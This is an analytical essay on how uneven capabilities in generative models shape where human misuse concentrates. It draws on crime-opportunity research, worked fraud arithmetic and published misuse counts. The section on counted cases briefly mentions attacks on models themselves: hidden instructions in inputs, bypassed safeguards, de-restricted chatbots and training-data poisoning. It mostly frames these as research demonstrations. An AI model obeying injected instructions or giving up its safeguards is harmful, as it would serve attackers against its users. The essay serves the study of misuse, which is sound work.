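# How capability gaps in generative models shape where misuse concentrates

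## The question and the terms it needs

Generative models are AI systems that learn patterns from large collections of examples and then produce new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Most people use them for work, study or amusement, but some use them to defraud, humiliate or attack others. What these people attempt depends on their aims and on what the models can do, and the two need not match. A burglar might want a program that opens any front door, which no text or image generator can supply, and few criminals have any use for a generator's ability to write competent verse in dozens of languages. Most real cases fall between these extremes, and the dispute about them is whether misuse concentrates where models are capable or where people strongly want to do harm.

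The distinction matters more because models improve unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that the same system excels on difficult tests and fails at some basic tasks. Models therefore become able to assist with different harms at different times, and with some harms not at all.

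### Misuse, ease, demand and the rest

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a generative model to do something harmful or to help with it. For example, someone misuses a chatbot by having it write a message in a landlord's name asking for a deposit on a flat that does not exist. A chatbot that tells a parent the wrong dose of cough syrup may do as much damage, but this is not misuse because nobody intended the harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft voluntary guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), use the term more narrowly, for harm to public safety or national security. That includes sexual images of real people made without their consent, but probably not a rental fraud. The wider sense suits a question about where misuse concentrates, because limiting the term to grave harms would decide part of the answer in advance.

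A *capability gap* is a task that a model does badly or unreliably although it does related tasks well. For example, an image generator might draw a convincing café but fill the menu board with nonsense words. A text-only chatbot's inability to draw is a limit rather than a gap, because nobody would expect it to produce images.

*Ease* is how little skill, time, money and risk a harmful task takes with the tools an attacker can reach. Posting a fake restaurant review with a free chatbot takes little of all four. The definition is limited to tools within reach because a model that a company uses only internally makes nothing easier for outsiders, however capable it is. Ease therefore depends on *accessible capability*, the part of a model's ability that attackers can still use given its price, safeguards and access restrictions. Attackers may be able to use nearly all the ability of an *open-weight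 model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

*Demand* is how much attackers want an outcome, whether or not any tool can deliver it. Thieves want to unlock stolen phones even when no software can do it. Demand is for the outcome and only indirectly for the means. Hardly anyone wants a fraudulent email for its own sake, and a person who wants money may find another way to take it if the first is blocked. *Displacement* is this movement of misuse to another tool, site or kind of act.

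*Uplift* is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it. Suppose a scammer who writes poor English uses a chatbot to write a fluent online advertisement for puppies that don't exist. Without the chatbot, the scammer would have copied somebody else's advertisement and got somewhat worse results. The uplift is only the difference between those two outcomes, and it may be close to zero for a scammer who already writes fluently.

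Organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways, several of which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares. The research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. A related term, *marginal risk*, means the risk that a particular model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new chatbot can therefore give the puppy seller a fair amount of uplift but add almost no marginal risk, because last year's chatbot could already write the advertisement.

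*Concentration* is the share of all misuse that falls in one kind of act. This share depends on whether one counts cases or harm, so a claim that misuse "concentrates" somewhere means little unless it is clear which is being counted. Suppose a town records 100 cases of misuse in a year, of which 95 are fake reviews that cost readers $20 per review and five are impersonation frauds that cost $20,000 each. Fake reviews make up 95% of the cases, but impersonation accounts for about 98% of the money lost.

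### Why a model can draw a face and misspell a sign

The image generators of a few years ago could draw a lifelike face next to a shop sign that nobody could read. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, traced much of the trouble to the way a request enters the model. Software first splits the request into words and pieces of words and replaces each with a number. A common word usually gets a single number. A component called the text encoder then turns these numbers into a representation that guides the drawing. The number for "coffee" can represent the drink, but it doesn't record that the word contains two f's, so the part of the model that draws has to produce letters that weren't in its input. Drawing a face doesn't require spelling, and small errors matter less because a slightly wider nose still looks like a nose, whereas one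 wrong letter spoils a word.

This account implies that encoders of this kind should have particular trouble spelling the most common words, which are the most likely to arrive as one indivisible unit, and Liu and colleagues observed this odd pattern. An encoder that reads individual characters greatly improved the lettering. But when used alone, it made pictures without lettering match their descriptions less well, so the researchers had to combine both sorts of encoder to avoid this loss. According to *UDiffText* (2023), the makers of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, blamed the same feature of their own text encoder.

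Lettering is one case with a fairly clear cause. Broader explanations focus on training. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) argues that training puts more optimization into some skills than others, so a few advance while related ones lag. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) gives a small-scale example in which networks that needed only one of five sums to make their predictions learned that sum and little of the other four. Tsiokos leaves open whether large systems behave the same way. Commercial incentives and convenience presumably matter too, since developers can most easily train skills whose results a machine can check, such as writing code.

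Capability gaps are hard to see from outside. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still hard to rely on, because small changes in wording or format can change whether it succeeds. Attackers, like other users, mostly discover the gaps when the model fails at something they try.

The gaps also change over time. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reports that the company called it a "step change", with dense text among the improvements. Researchers have responded with harder tests. *UltraText Bench* (2026) tests whether a generated receipt keeps each price beside its item and whether a form keeps its fields. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 copes at every difficulty level, while Qwen-Image-2512, a model with downloadable weights, handles light text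 well and heavier text much worse. Whether the lettering gap has closed therefore depends on which model a person can access. *GenOlympiad* (2026) still finds leading image models uneven on quantities, physical consistency and spatial reasoning.

### Three answers, and one false receipt

A small fraud helps to separate the possible answers. An employee wants to claim expenses for a dinner that never took place. An image generator with the lettering gap can draw a receipt, but the text is too garbled for the accounts department to accept. The question is what happens to false expense claims once the gap closes and the generator can produce a readable receipt.

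If misuse follows ease, they rise, and many of the new ones come from employees who would never have bothered with a photo editor. On this view, many people are mildly dishonest but fewer will work at it, so effort and the fear of discovery are the main restraints. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lends some support, observing that many tools for making fake content are free or cheap, require no technical expertise and leave their users anonymous. Most reported misuse also needs little skill, which fits the view. But the view does not easily explain the limericks, because ease without a motive produces no misuse. Anyone who holds it must assume that there is always some desire to commit nearly every harmful act, and that acts differ less in how much people want to commit them than in how much work they take.

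If misuse follows demand, AI only replaces older tools. Employees who pad their expenses already did so with blank receipt books or a colleague's restaurant bill. They switch to an image generator because it is quicker, and the number of false claims stays about the same. This is *substitution*, in which existing offenders use AI for an act they already committed by other means. The U.S. AI Safety Institute makes a related point when it warns that bad actors may already have tools that serve them better than a general-purpose model would. On this view, uplift is generally small, and the frauds and abuses that were popular before generative AI would predict the AI-assisted ones fairly well. Evidence against this view would be an act that stayed rare for years although people plainly wanted the outcome, and then became common once a model could do it.

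The remaining answer is that misuse appears only where demand exists and a model has just removed the *bottleneck*, the step that most limits a harmful act's success or raises its cost. On this view, false claims jump soon after the gap closes if the dishonest employee was held back by the lack of a plausible receipt. Better lettering makes no difference if the obstacle was an accountant who compares every receipt with the company card statement.

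The argument for this position is that harm usually takes several steps. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes a chain of tasks, only some of which models help with, and adds that many harms also need physical equipment or a means of distribution. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno in 2026 for CSIS, a Washington think tank, pictures a ladder and a gate. The rungs are what an actor already has, such as expertise, money, materials or an audience, and the gate is the height at which the harm becomes feasible. AI adds rungs, but what the actor still lacks matters as much as what AI adds. For example, a propagandist can use a chatbot to produce plenty of articles but may still have no readers.

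After a surge in some kind of misuse, an analyst can nearly always find a bottleneck that some model removed, so the bottleneck view is easy to support in hindsight. The view is useful only if someone names the bottleneck beforehand and predicts what will happen once a model removes it and what will not happen until then.

In practice the answers overlap, because any attacker who weighs the likely payoff against the difficulty considers both ease and demand. The answers differ on which of the two varies more from one harmful act to the next, and on whether gradual increases in ease matter much before the hardest step becomes feasible.

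### What developers and authorities would do differently

A company about to release a model cannot test it for every harm. Some tests need scarce experts, and others would be dangerous or unethical to run realistically. If misuse concentrates where a model makes it easiest, the company should start with what the new model does markedly better than the old one and ask whom that ability might hurt. If misuse follows demand, the company should start with existing crimes and test whether the model works better than the tools offenders already have. If misuse depends on bottlenecks, the company should break a harm that people want to cause into steps and test the model on the step that stops them now, which takes longer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to consider elements of all three views, including the motives and number of possible attackers, the tasks they must complete and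 the alternatives open to them, but a team with only a month before release still has to choose what to test first.

Capability gaps make the choice harder, because success or failure at one task may be a poor guide to performance on another that looks similar. The same guidelines suggest that weak performance on a single step can be a strong sign that a model will fail at the whole task. That seems right for a model working alone, but it is much less reassuring when a person is using the model, because the person may be able to do the failed step themselves, for example by typing the correct total onto a garbled receipt.

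Restrictions on what a model can do tend to affect legitimate users too, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. A rule against any text about violence would stop some threats, but it would also stop a student from discussing a war novel. Where possible, they prefer to act later, by keeping harmful material from spreading or by punishing offenders and helping victims. They reserve capability restrictions mainly for cases where the harm is severe or the later measures work badly. The value of a restriction also depends on how offenders respond. If a little extra effort deters most of them, even a safeguard that some can bypass prevents a good deal of misuse. But if they just go back to their photo editors, the restriction burdens legitimate users with very little benefit to the public.

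Police forces, regulators, banks and schools have to choose what to prepare for with incomplete information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may be ineffective or harmful but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. It also notes that systematic data on how often AI-generated content harms people remain limited. An authority that thinks misuse follows demand can plan from its existing crime figures, while one that thinks misuse follows ease has to track what each new generation of models does well, even in areas where it has seen no trouble yet. On the bottleneck view, an authority would list what offenders want to do but currently cannot, note what stops them in each case, and give priority to protecting the obstacles that still hold. CSIS recommends this approach for biology, where firms that make DNA to order can screen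 their customers and the sequences they request. An accounts department can apply it by continuing to check receipts against the card statement, even when the receipts look genuine.

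## How cost, payoff and the hardest step decide which misuse is attempted

Someone who is thinking of committing a fraud has something to gain, something to spend and some chance of failing. The competing answers about the false receipt put their weight on different parts of that decision, so it is worth writing the decision out. An attacker attempts an act when:

(chance of success × payoff) − cost − expected punishment > value of the best alternative

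The payoff is what success is worth to the attacker, measured by what they would give up to get it. The cost is the money, time and effort that one attempt takes. Expected punishment is the chance of getting caught multiplied by how bad the penalty would be, so a 2% chance of a penalty that the attacker would pay 5,000 to avoid counts as 100. The best alternative might be another offence, legal work, the same act without AI, or doing nothing, which is worth zero. A forger who clears 150 per document with a photo editor has no reason to switch to an image generator if they would clear only 120 with it, however good its images are.

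Demand enters this decision through the payoff. Ease enters through the cost, the punishment and the chance of success.

### A fraud in four steps

Most harmful acts take several steps, and every step has to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole act succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

A rental fraudster has to get an advertisement for a non-existent flat past a website's checks, draw a reply, convince the applicant on a live video call, and collect the deposit before a bank stops the payment. If the chances of success at these steps are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, multiplying them shows that the fraud works 6.48% of the time. With a payoff of 1,000 and a cost of 100 per attempt, and ignoring punishment, the fraudster loses about 35 per attempt on average.

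If a chatbot writes advertisements that always get through, the first 0.9 becomes 1 and the fraud works 7.2% of the time, so the fraudster still loses an average of 28 per attempt. Perfecting all three of the easier steps would raise the chance of success only to 10%, where the fraudster breaks even. But if AI-generated video instead raises the chance of surviving the call from 0.1 to 0.5, the fraud works 32.4% of the time and the fraudster makes an average profit of 224 per attempt.

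The overall chance of success is the product of the success rates of the individual steps. Improving a step that already works nine times in ten can raise that product by a ninth at most, while improving one that works one time in ten can raise it tenfold. In this example the fraudster breaks even when the call succeeds about 15% of the time, so attempts are worth making, and repeating, only above that rate. Misuse therefore hardly changes while the easy steps improve, and starts abruptly when the hardest step stops being a bottleneck.

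That is the case for one fraudster. With many fraudsters, the fraud may start less abruptly, depending on the deposits they can get as well as on the tool. At the original odds, the fraud pays for anyone who can get a deposit above about 1,540. Perfect advertisements lower that figure to about 1,390, and the better video call lowers it to about 310. If nearly all deposits lie between 500 and 1,300, the better video call makes the fraud profitable for nearly everyone, while perfect advertisements make it profitable for almost no one. If deposits range from 100 to 100,000, some fraudsters were already at work and the change is more gradual.

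Cheaper attempts can have the same effect as better odds. If AI halves the cost to 50, the original fraud makes a profit of about 15, even though the video call is as hard as ever. So a bottleneck can be the most expensive step rather than the one least likely to succeed, and a Google DeepMind team uses cost to find bottlenecks in cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, prefer to use likelihood, which they think may carry over better from one kind of harm to another. Cost is probably the better guide where attackers make millions of attempts and expect nearly all of them to fail.

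Two biology studies that CSIS cites suggest that AI can help with one step of a task without helping people complete the whole task. In one, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people attempted the laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed it. The studies were separate, and a trial of that size could miss a small effect, but the results are consistent with writing the protocol not being the hard part.

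Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply similar arithmetic to whole populations of attackers. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt works and the damage it does, first without AI and then with it. The estimated risk rose with AI in seven of the nine kinds of cyberattack they modelled, and none of the four quantities accounted for most of the rise. That fits the decision rule quite well, because better odds make an act worth attempting for more people and more often. But these are estimates, not observations, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Nine security specialists who were asked about one of the attacks disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances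 of success. Some of that difference arises only because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even so, the chance of success at each step seems easier to estimate than the number of people who will attempt the attack.

### What would count against each answer

All three answers imply that AI-assisted cases will rise after a gap closes, so a rise doesn't show which one is right. Suppose a city has 1,000 rental frauds a year, none of them involving AI. Video tools then become good enough to use, and the next year 600 frauds involve them. If the total is still 1,000, fraudsters have only changed tools, but if it is 1,600, the tools have probably added frauds.

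If misuse follows demand, the total should be near 1,000, and rental fraud should keep roughly its old share of all fraud. A total of 1,600 would be evidence against this view, particularly if many of the new fraudsters had no history of fraud and deposits had not risen.

If ease determines which misuse people attempt, easier kinds should be more common, and the mix should shift a little with each improvement in the models. Rental fraud, for example, should already have grown when chatbots started to write better advertisements, well before anyone could fake a video call. It would count against this view if an act became very easy but stayed rare while people kept putting effort into harder ones.

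On the bottleneck view, the better advertisements make almost no difference. Fraud grows only once the call is manageable, and only in schemes that need a call. Steady growth while the call was still as hard as before would count against this view. So would a flat total after the tools had made the call easy, unless the view's defenders had already named a further obstacle, such as the bank. A forecast is also easier to test if it includes a number. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage can clearly be shown wrong, while a forecast of a "significant" rise hardly can.

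The 600 extra rental frauds might come from people who used to sell fake concert tickets and switched because rental fraud is more profitable. Rental fraud would then be up by 60% with no increase in fraud overall, so an analyst also has to count similar offences, such as ticket fraud.

### Opportunity as a cause of crime

Criminologists developed this approach, which they call the rational choice perspective, by studying burglars, shoplifters and car thieves long before generative AI. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), a report for Britain's Home Office, describes offenders as people who act with a purpose but decide quickly, with poor information, and consider only a few of the benefits and risks. They worry more about being stopped on the spot than about eventual punishment. The punishment term in the formula should therefore be much smaller than it would be if it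 were based on legal penalties alone.

Felson and Clarke also insist on analysing very specific offences. A joyrider wants a car with good acceleration, a thief who sells parts may prefer an older model, and someone who just wants to get home takes whatever is easiest to start. The law may treat all three as car theft, but their payoffs and obstacles differ. "Deepfakes" and "AI fraud" are likewise too broad for anyone to identify their bottleneck.

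Their central claim is that opportunity causes crime, rather than only determining where and when it happens. One of their arguments is that nobody can commit a crime without the physical means to do it. This is weak support, because many conditions, such as the presence of oxygen, are necessary for a crime without explaining why it happens. The better evidence comes from cases in which the opportunity changed and the motive presumably did not.

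In 1980 Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse now stood out unless they had a helmet with them. Recorded motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986, though nobody had tried to make young men less interested in motorcycles. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000 over the same years, and bicycle thefts ended lower than they began.

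A case from the London Underground, where the easier fraud was far more common despite its lower payoff, comes even closer to separating ease from demand. Ticket machines accepted a 10p coin wrapped in silver foil as a 50p piece, a trick any schoolchild could manage, and at the peak they took in nearly 95,000 of these a month. After engineers fixed the fault, fake £1 coins appeared. Each bought twice as much travel, but making one required metalworking skill and equipment, and the machines never took in more than 3,500 a month. The fake coins also appeared at stations where the foil coins had not been a problem, so Felson and Clarke doubt that the same people were responsible.

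Ease alone does not always decide which crimes are attempted. Clarke (1999) observes in *Hot Products* that burglars take televisions and video recorders but usually leave microwave ovens and food processors, which are about as valuable and as easy to reach, seemingly because thieves and their customers enjoy televisions more. Clarke also describes the reverse case, in which ease changed and demand presumably did not. In the American West, robbers held up wagons and trains carrying silver from the mines, and the robberies stopped when the owners cast the silver in 600-pound lumps.

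Clarke sums up what thieves look for in the acronym CRAVED: goods that are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. The first three mostly describe how easy the theft is, while "valuable" and "enjoyable" describe demand. "Disposable" means easy to sell, and Clarke suspects that this attribute may decide how much of a product thieves take. The hardest step in theft may therefore be selling the goods. When American police set up a fake business to buy stolen cars, hoping to catch the thieves, car theft in the surrounding area increased. A forger faces a similar problem, since a forged document is of little use unless somebody will accept it.

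Clarke warns that a list of the most stolen goods measures both "what thieves desire and what they are able to steal", and having a lot of data does not by itself separate the two. For example, supermarkets keep cigarettes behind a counter because people steal them, so the list understates how much thieves want them. A count of AI misuse likewise mixes what people want to do with what they are able to do.

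### Substitution and displacement

Both substitution and displacement depend on the last term in the formula, the best alternative. An attacker changes tools when a new one pays better, and moves elsewhere when the next best route is still worth taking. For example, a company might withdraw the video tool that earned the rental fraudster 224 per attempt. If the fraudster's next best fraud is worth 180, they lose 44 and switch to it, and the public faces a different fraud. If it is worth nothing, the fraudster stops.

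Felson and Clarke distinguish displacement to another place, time, target, method or kind of crime, and expect it only when the benefits of moving exceed the costs. *Understanding crime displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) introduced "choice-structuring properties", the opportunities, costs and benefits particular to a kind of crime, to predict where offenders will go. Offenders move most readily between crimes with similar properties. A joyrider who finds a sports car locked will probably not settle for the old estate car next to it, because it offers none of what the joyrider wanted.

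Measured displacement has usually been modest. Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, reviewed the research for the Dutch Ministry of Justice. By Felson and Clarke's account, 22 of the 55 studies found no displacement, 33 found some, and in none did the displaced crime equal the crime prevented. In one exception to the usual pattern, Britain required steering locks on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to the many older cars without them. Hesseling also mentions researchers who doubt that anyone can confirm the extent of displacement, because its different forms may operate at the same time. For example, a study that only monitors neighbouring car parks would miss a car thief who had switched to credit card fraud.

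It is unclear how well these findings apply to AI. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that American phone companies made it much harder to "clone" mobile phones, which meant copying a customer's phone so that the calls went on that customer's bill. By December 1999 cloning had almost disappeared. The next most common phone fraud, opening an account under a false name, did not grow to replace it, perhaps because criminals could mass-produce clones but not false accounts. A generative model can mass-produce more than one kind of thing. The chatbot that wrote the rental advertisement can write one for concert tickets a minute later, and the offender needs no new skills or equipment. Acts that had little in common for offenders in 1999 may now share most of their choice-structuring properties. If so, displacement would be easier than it was for car thieves. Site closures and new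 laws give a more direct test.

### Habit, status and compulsion

Many people doubt that offenders weigh costs and payoffs, because men start fights over trivial things, habitual thieves steal without thinking, and some offenders seem unable to stop. Barnes, a criminologist, describes older "hydraulic" theories, in which offenders are almost compelled to commit crimes and find another opportunity when one is blocked. If these theories were right, making misuse harder would achieve almost nothing, and the kinds of misuse people attempt would depend on what drives them to it.

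On status, Felson and Clarke reply that a payoff need not be money. Their example is a man in a pub who comes back from the toilet to find somebody in his chair. He has had a few drinks and people are watching, so he fights to avoid looking weak. The fight seems idiotic the next morning, but it had a purpose at the time. On habit, Cornish and Clarke's *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (2003) separates the decision to take up a kind of crime from the decisions made while committing it. A habitual offender no longer reconsiders the first decision, but still notices whether a window is open.

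Evidence suggests that opportunity affects even behaviour that seems compulsive. Drug users change the amount and kind of drugs they take when supplies change, which they would not do if the drive were irresistible. Felson and Clarke also cite suicide, perhaps the hardest case for any theory of opportunity. In 1958 domestic gas accounted for about half of the 5,298 suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually replaced the poisonous gas with a kind that contained no carbon monoxide. By 1975 the total had fallen to 3,693, while suicide was generally increasing elsewhere in Europe. Most of the people who would have used gas evidently did not turn to another method. If ease matters even for suicide, it is hard to argue that it does not matter for expense fraud.

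The psychologist Richard Wortley, to whom Cornish and Clarke were replying, raises a subtler objection. He argues that a situation can create the motive for an offence as well as the opportunity, by prompting people, putting them under social pressure, making the act seem permissible or provoking them. Cornish and Clarke accept that this happens but regard it as a special case, and say that most offenders already have a motive when they enter the situation. They do allow for "mundane" offenders, basically law-abiding people with scruples who commit minor offences they can excuse to themselves, such as fiddling expenses.

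This special case may be rather common in AI misuse. The employee with the false receipt is a mundane offender, and so are many students and teenagers who would never look for criminal tools. An app that advertises a harmful function gives people the idea and makes it seem that others are doing it. The formula could include a moral cost that the app lowers, but then the same tool would make people want the act more as well as making it easier, so ease and demand would no longer vary separately.

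The formula's flexibility is also a weakness, because once the payoff can include pride, revenge or relief, we can say after the fact that any act was worth it. The formula is more reliable for predicting changes in behavior than for explaining how much people value things. It can't be used to explain why a man values his chair so highly, but it implies that fewer men will fight over chairs if the fight becomes harder to start.

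### Where the arithmetic fails

The multiplication assumed that the steps were independent, but they rarely are. A more convincing advertisement may attract more trusting applicants, who are easier to convince on the call. If perfecting the advertisement also raises the chance of success on the call from 0.1 to 0.2, the fraudster's loss of 28 becomes a gain of 44. An analyst would therefore be wrong to dismiss the advertisement as an easy step. Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network, which shows which probabilities depend on which others, partly because it can represent such links, although someone still has to estimate their strength.

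An unreliable tool can still remove a bottleneck if the attacker can check its output in private and try again. Suppose an image generator garbles nine receipts out of ten. If the failures are random, the employee who makes ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one good receipt, and can submit the best without the accounts department seeing the others. An equally unreliable tool can leave the bottleneck in place for the fraudster on the video call, because each failure loses an applicant. Retrying also does not help with a task that the model gets wrong every time.

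Attackers also act on beliefs that may be out of date. Felson and Clarke describe a bus company in the north of England that fitted cameras to five of its 80 buses. Three of the cameras were dummies, yet vandalism fell across the whole fleet. Such mistakes wear off, as they did with the breathalyser, which at first reduced drunk driving by more than the real risk of a test justified. Drivers then learned how small the risk was and went back to their old habits. With a new AI tool, some people will try things it cannot do, and others will not hear for months that it can now do what they want, so misuse may surge well after the capability gap has closed.

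Defenders also adapt, and once rental fraud becomes common, banks may start to hold payments to new recipients. If that cuts the fraudster's chance of collecting the deposit from 0.8 to 0.2, the fraudster loses 19 per attempt on average, even though the video tool works as well as before. The bottleneck is now getting the payment past the bank. The measures that Anderljung and Hazell compare act on different terms of the formula. Restrictions on a model affect the cost and the chance of success, stopping harmful material from spreading reduces the payoff, and later consequences for the offender raise the expected punishment.

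Clarke borrows the idea of a "crime harvest" from two other criminologists. A company releases a product without much thought for crime, offenders exploit it, and the company then redesigns it. An analyst who measures misuse before the harvest or after the redesign will find little of it, and might wrongly conclude that nobody wanted to commit it.

The formula is hardest to apply to acts with no cash payoff, such as making a sexual image of a classmate. These acts have no market price, and the harm to the victim doesn't show how much the offender values the image. What people did before the tool existed is partial evidence of that value. Someone who spent ten hours faking a photograph by hand must have thought it was worth at least ten hours of work. People who would have spent only five minutes are missing from earlier records because faking a photograph then took longer than that.

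## What counts of misuse can show about ease and demand

Nobody has a full list of the harmful acts that people commit with generative models, so researchers work from partial lists of what journalists, companies and victims report. In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues compiled an early list of 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They concluded that most misuse exploits easily accessible capabilities and takes minimal technical expertise. This seems to directly support the view that misuse follows ease, so it matters how they counted the cases.

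### 191 cases from the press

The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind or its sister company Jigsaw, drew up a first list of tactics from earlier literature. To find cases, they used a monitoring tool that scans millions of sources, including news sites, blogs, X and Reddit. They also searched manually, pairing words such as "deepfake" or "Midjourney" with words such as "abuse" or "fake". Two researchers read each report independently and noted the tactics involved, and the team revised its list as new patterns appeared. They discussed disagreements until they reached consensus, but they don't report how often the two readers had agreed beforehand. Where they could, they also recorded one main goal per case, which they call "an educated guess".

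Ten of the tactics exploit things that models are supposed to do, such as imitating a voice. The researchers counted how often each appeared in each medium:

| Tactic | Image | Text | Audio | Video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation (acting as a real person) | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 | 56 |
| Sockpuppeting (acting as an invented person) | 17 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 48 |
| Scaling and amplification | 15 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 44 |
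| Falsification (fake events, evidence or documents) | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 34 |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Appropriated likeness (a static fake of a real person) | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Targeting and personalisation | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Counterfeit (imitated works or brands) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
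| Total | 86 | 78 | 51 | 43 | 258 |

The total exceeds 191 because one case can involve several tactics and media. Impersonation was the most common tactic, and 49 of its 56 entries involved audio or video. Inventing a person mostly required a profile picture and some text.

A separate count pairs each tactic with the offender's goal. The rarer goals, such as parody, extremism and wider reach, are combined here under "other":

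| Tactic | Opinion manipulation | Profit | Fraud | Harassment | Cyberattack | Research | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 20 | 2 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Scaling and amplification | 5 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sockpuppeting | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Falsification | 14 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sexual images of adults | 1 | 11 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Appropriated likeness | 12 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
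| Intellectual property infringement | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Targeting and personalisation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfeit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacks on models themselves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 2 |
| Total | 66 | 51 | 45 | 16 | 3 | 37 | 31 |
| Share | 26.5% | 20.5% | 18.1% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 14.9% | 12.4% |

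The percentages are shares of 249 pairings, although the paper's text describes them as shares of cases. A propaganda campaign that used both invented people and mass-produced posts therefore counts twice, and the three cyberattack entries may come from only two cases. The research column consists of tests and demonstrations, which are not misuse because nobody meant any harm. Without that column, the share for opinion manipulation rises to 31%, for fraud to 21% and for cyberattacks to 1.4%.

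Nearly nine in ten cases involved a model's ordinary capabilities. The rest were attacks on the model itself, such as hiding instructions in its input or bypassing its safeguards. Almost all of these attacks were research demonstrations. Marchal and colleagues found only two outside research: a tool for spoiling training data, which artists used to protect their work from scraping, and a chatbot with its restrictions removed.

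The fraud column contains 22 entries for impersonation and one for falsification, a difference that fits three explanations. The bottleneck view would predict it, because voice cloning already worked well at the time while image generators still garbled lettering. Forgers may also have been content with their photo editors, or journalists may not have heard about false receipts that fooled an accounts department.

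Marchal and colleagues are similarly cautious about their main result. They suggest that fakes of real people are common because the many photographs and recordings online make them easy to produce, but they add that such cases may simply attract more press attention than others.

### Why a low-skill majority proves little

People without technical skills vastly outnumber people with them, so they would commit most misuse even if skill made people far more likely to offend. Suppose a country has a million unskilled people and 1,000 skilled hackers. If one in 1,000 of the unskilled misuses a model and one in five of the hackers does, there are 1,000 unskilled offenders and 200 skilled ones. Unskilled people make up 83% of offenders, although a hacker is 200 times as likely to misuse a model.

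Skilled offenders are also harder to see. If journalists report one in 20 of the unskilled cases and one in 100 of the skilled ones, 50 unskilled cases and two skilled ones reach the press, and the low-skill share rises to 96%. Marchal and colleagues expect a bias in this direction. They mention the use of AI to disguise malicious code so that it gets past filters, a kind of misuse that the public never sees and that the affected companies may prefer to keep quiet.

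As with Clarke's lists of stolen goods, the more serious problem is that nobody counted what people wanted to do but didn't. A thief who asked a chatbot how to empty a company's bank account, got nowhere and gave up would not be among the 191 cases. A test of whether ease affects misuse would have to compare acts that people want to commit about equally but that differ in difficulty, including those too difficult to attempt.

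The nine-in-ten figure is also poorly suited to separating ease from demand, because it would look much the same if demand decided everything. It compares ordinary uses of a model with attacks on the model, and few criminals want to corrupt a model for its own sake. When a fraudster gets round a chatbot's safeguards to write scam emails, the press will probably report the fraud rather than the attack on the chatbot.

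Marchal and colleagues also make an argument about demand. Impersonation scams, forgery and invented personas all existed before generative AI, and in their view cheap tools have made these tactics more potent and drawn in a wider range of people. Wider participation would be good evidence for ease. But their collection begins in January 2023, so it has no earlier period to compare with and can't show that the people involved are new to such acts. Showing that would require knowing how much of the same offence was low-skill before the tools arrived.

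### Press, accounts, hotlines and forums

Press reports have different biases from other records. They favour famous victims and visible fakes, and they depend on where somebody looks. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 entries added between May and July 2026 to the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of news reports. Of the 25 political entries, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, an editor at the database, had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched older local press coverage for more. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of frequency.

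Even the total depends heavily on method. The database had reached entry number 1,618 by the end of July 2026, while the OECD listed about 18,900 incidents and hazards in November 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system that draws on a service processing over 150,000 news articles a day. Both collections rely on the news, but the OECD also counts hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm, which explains some of the gap.

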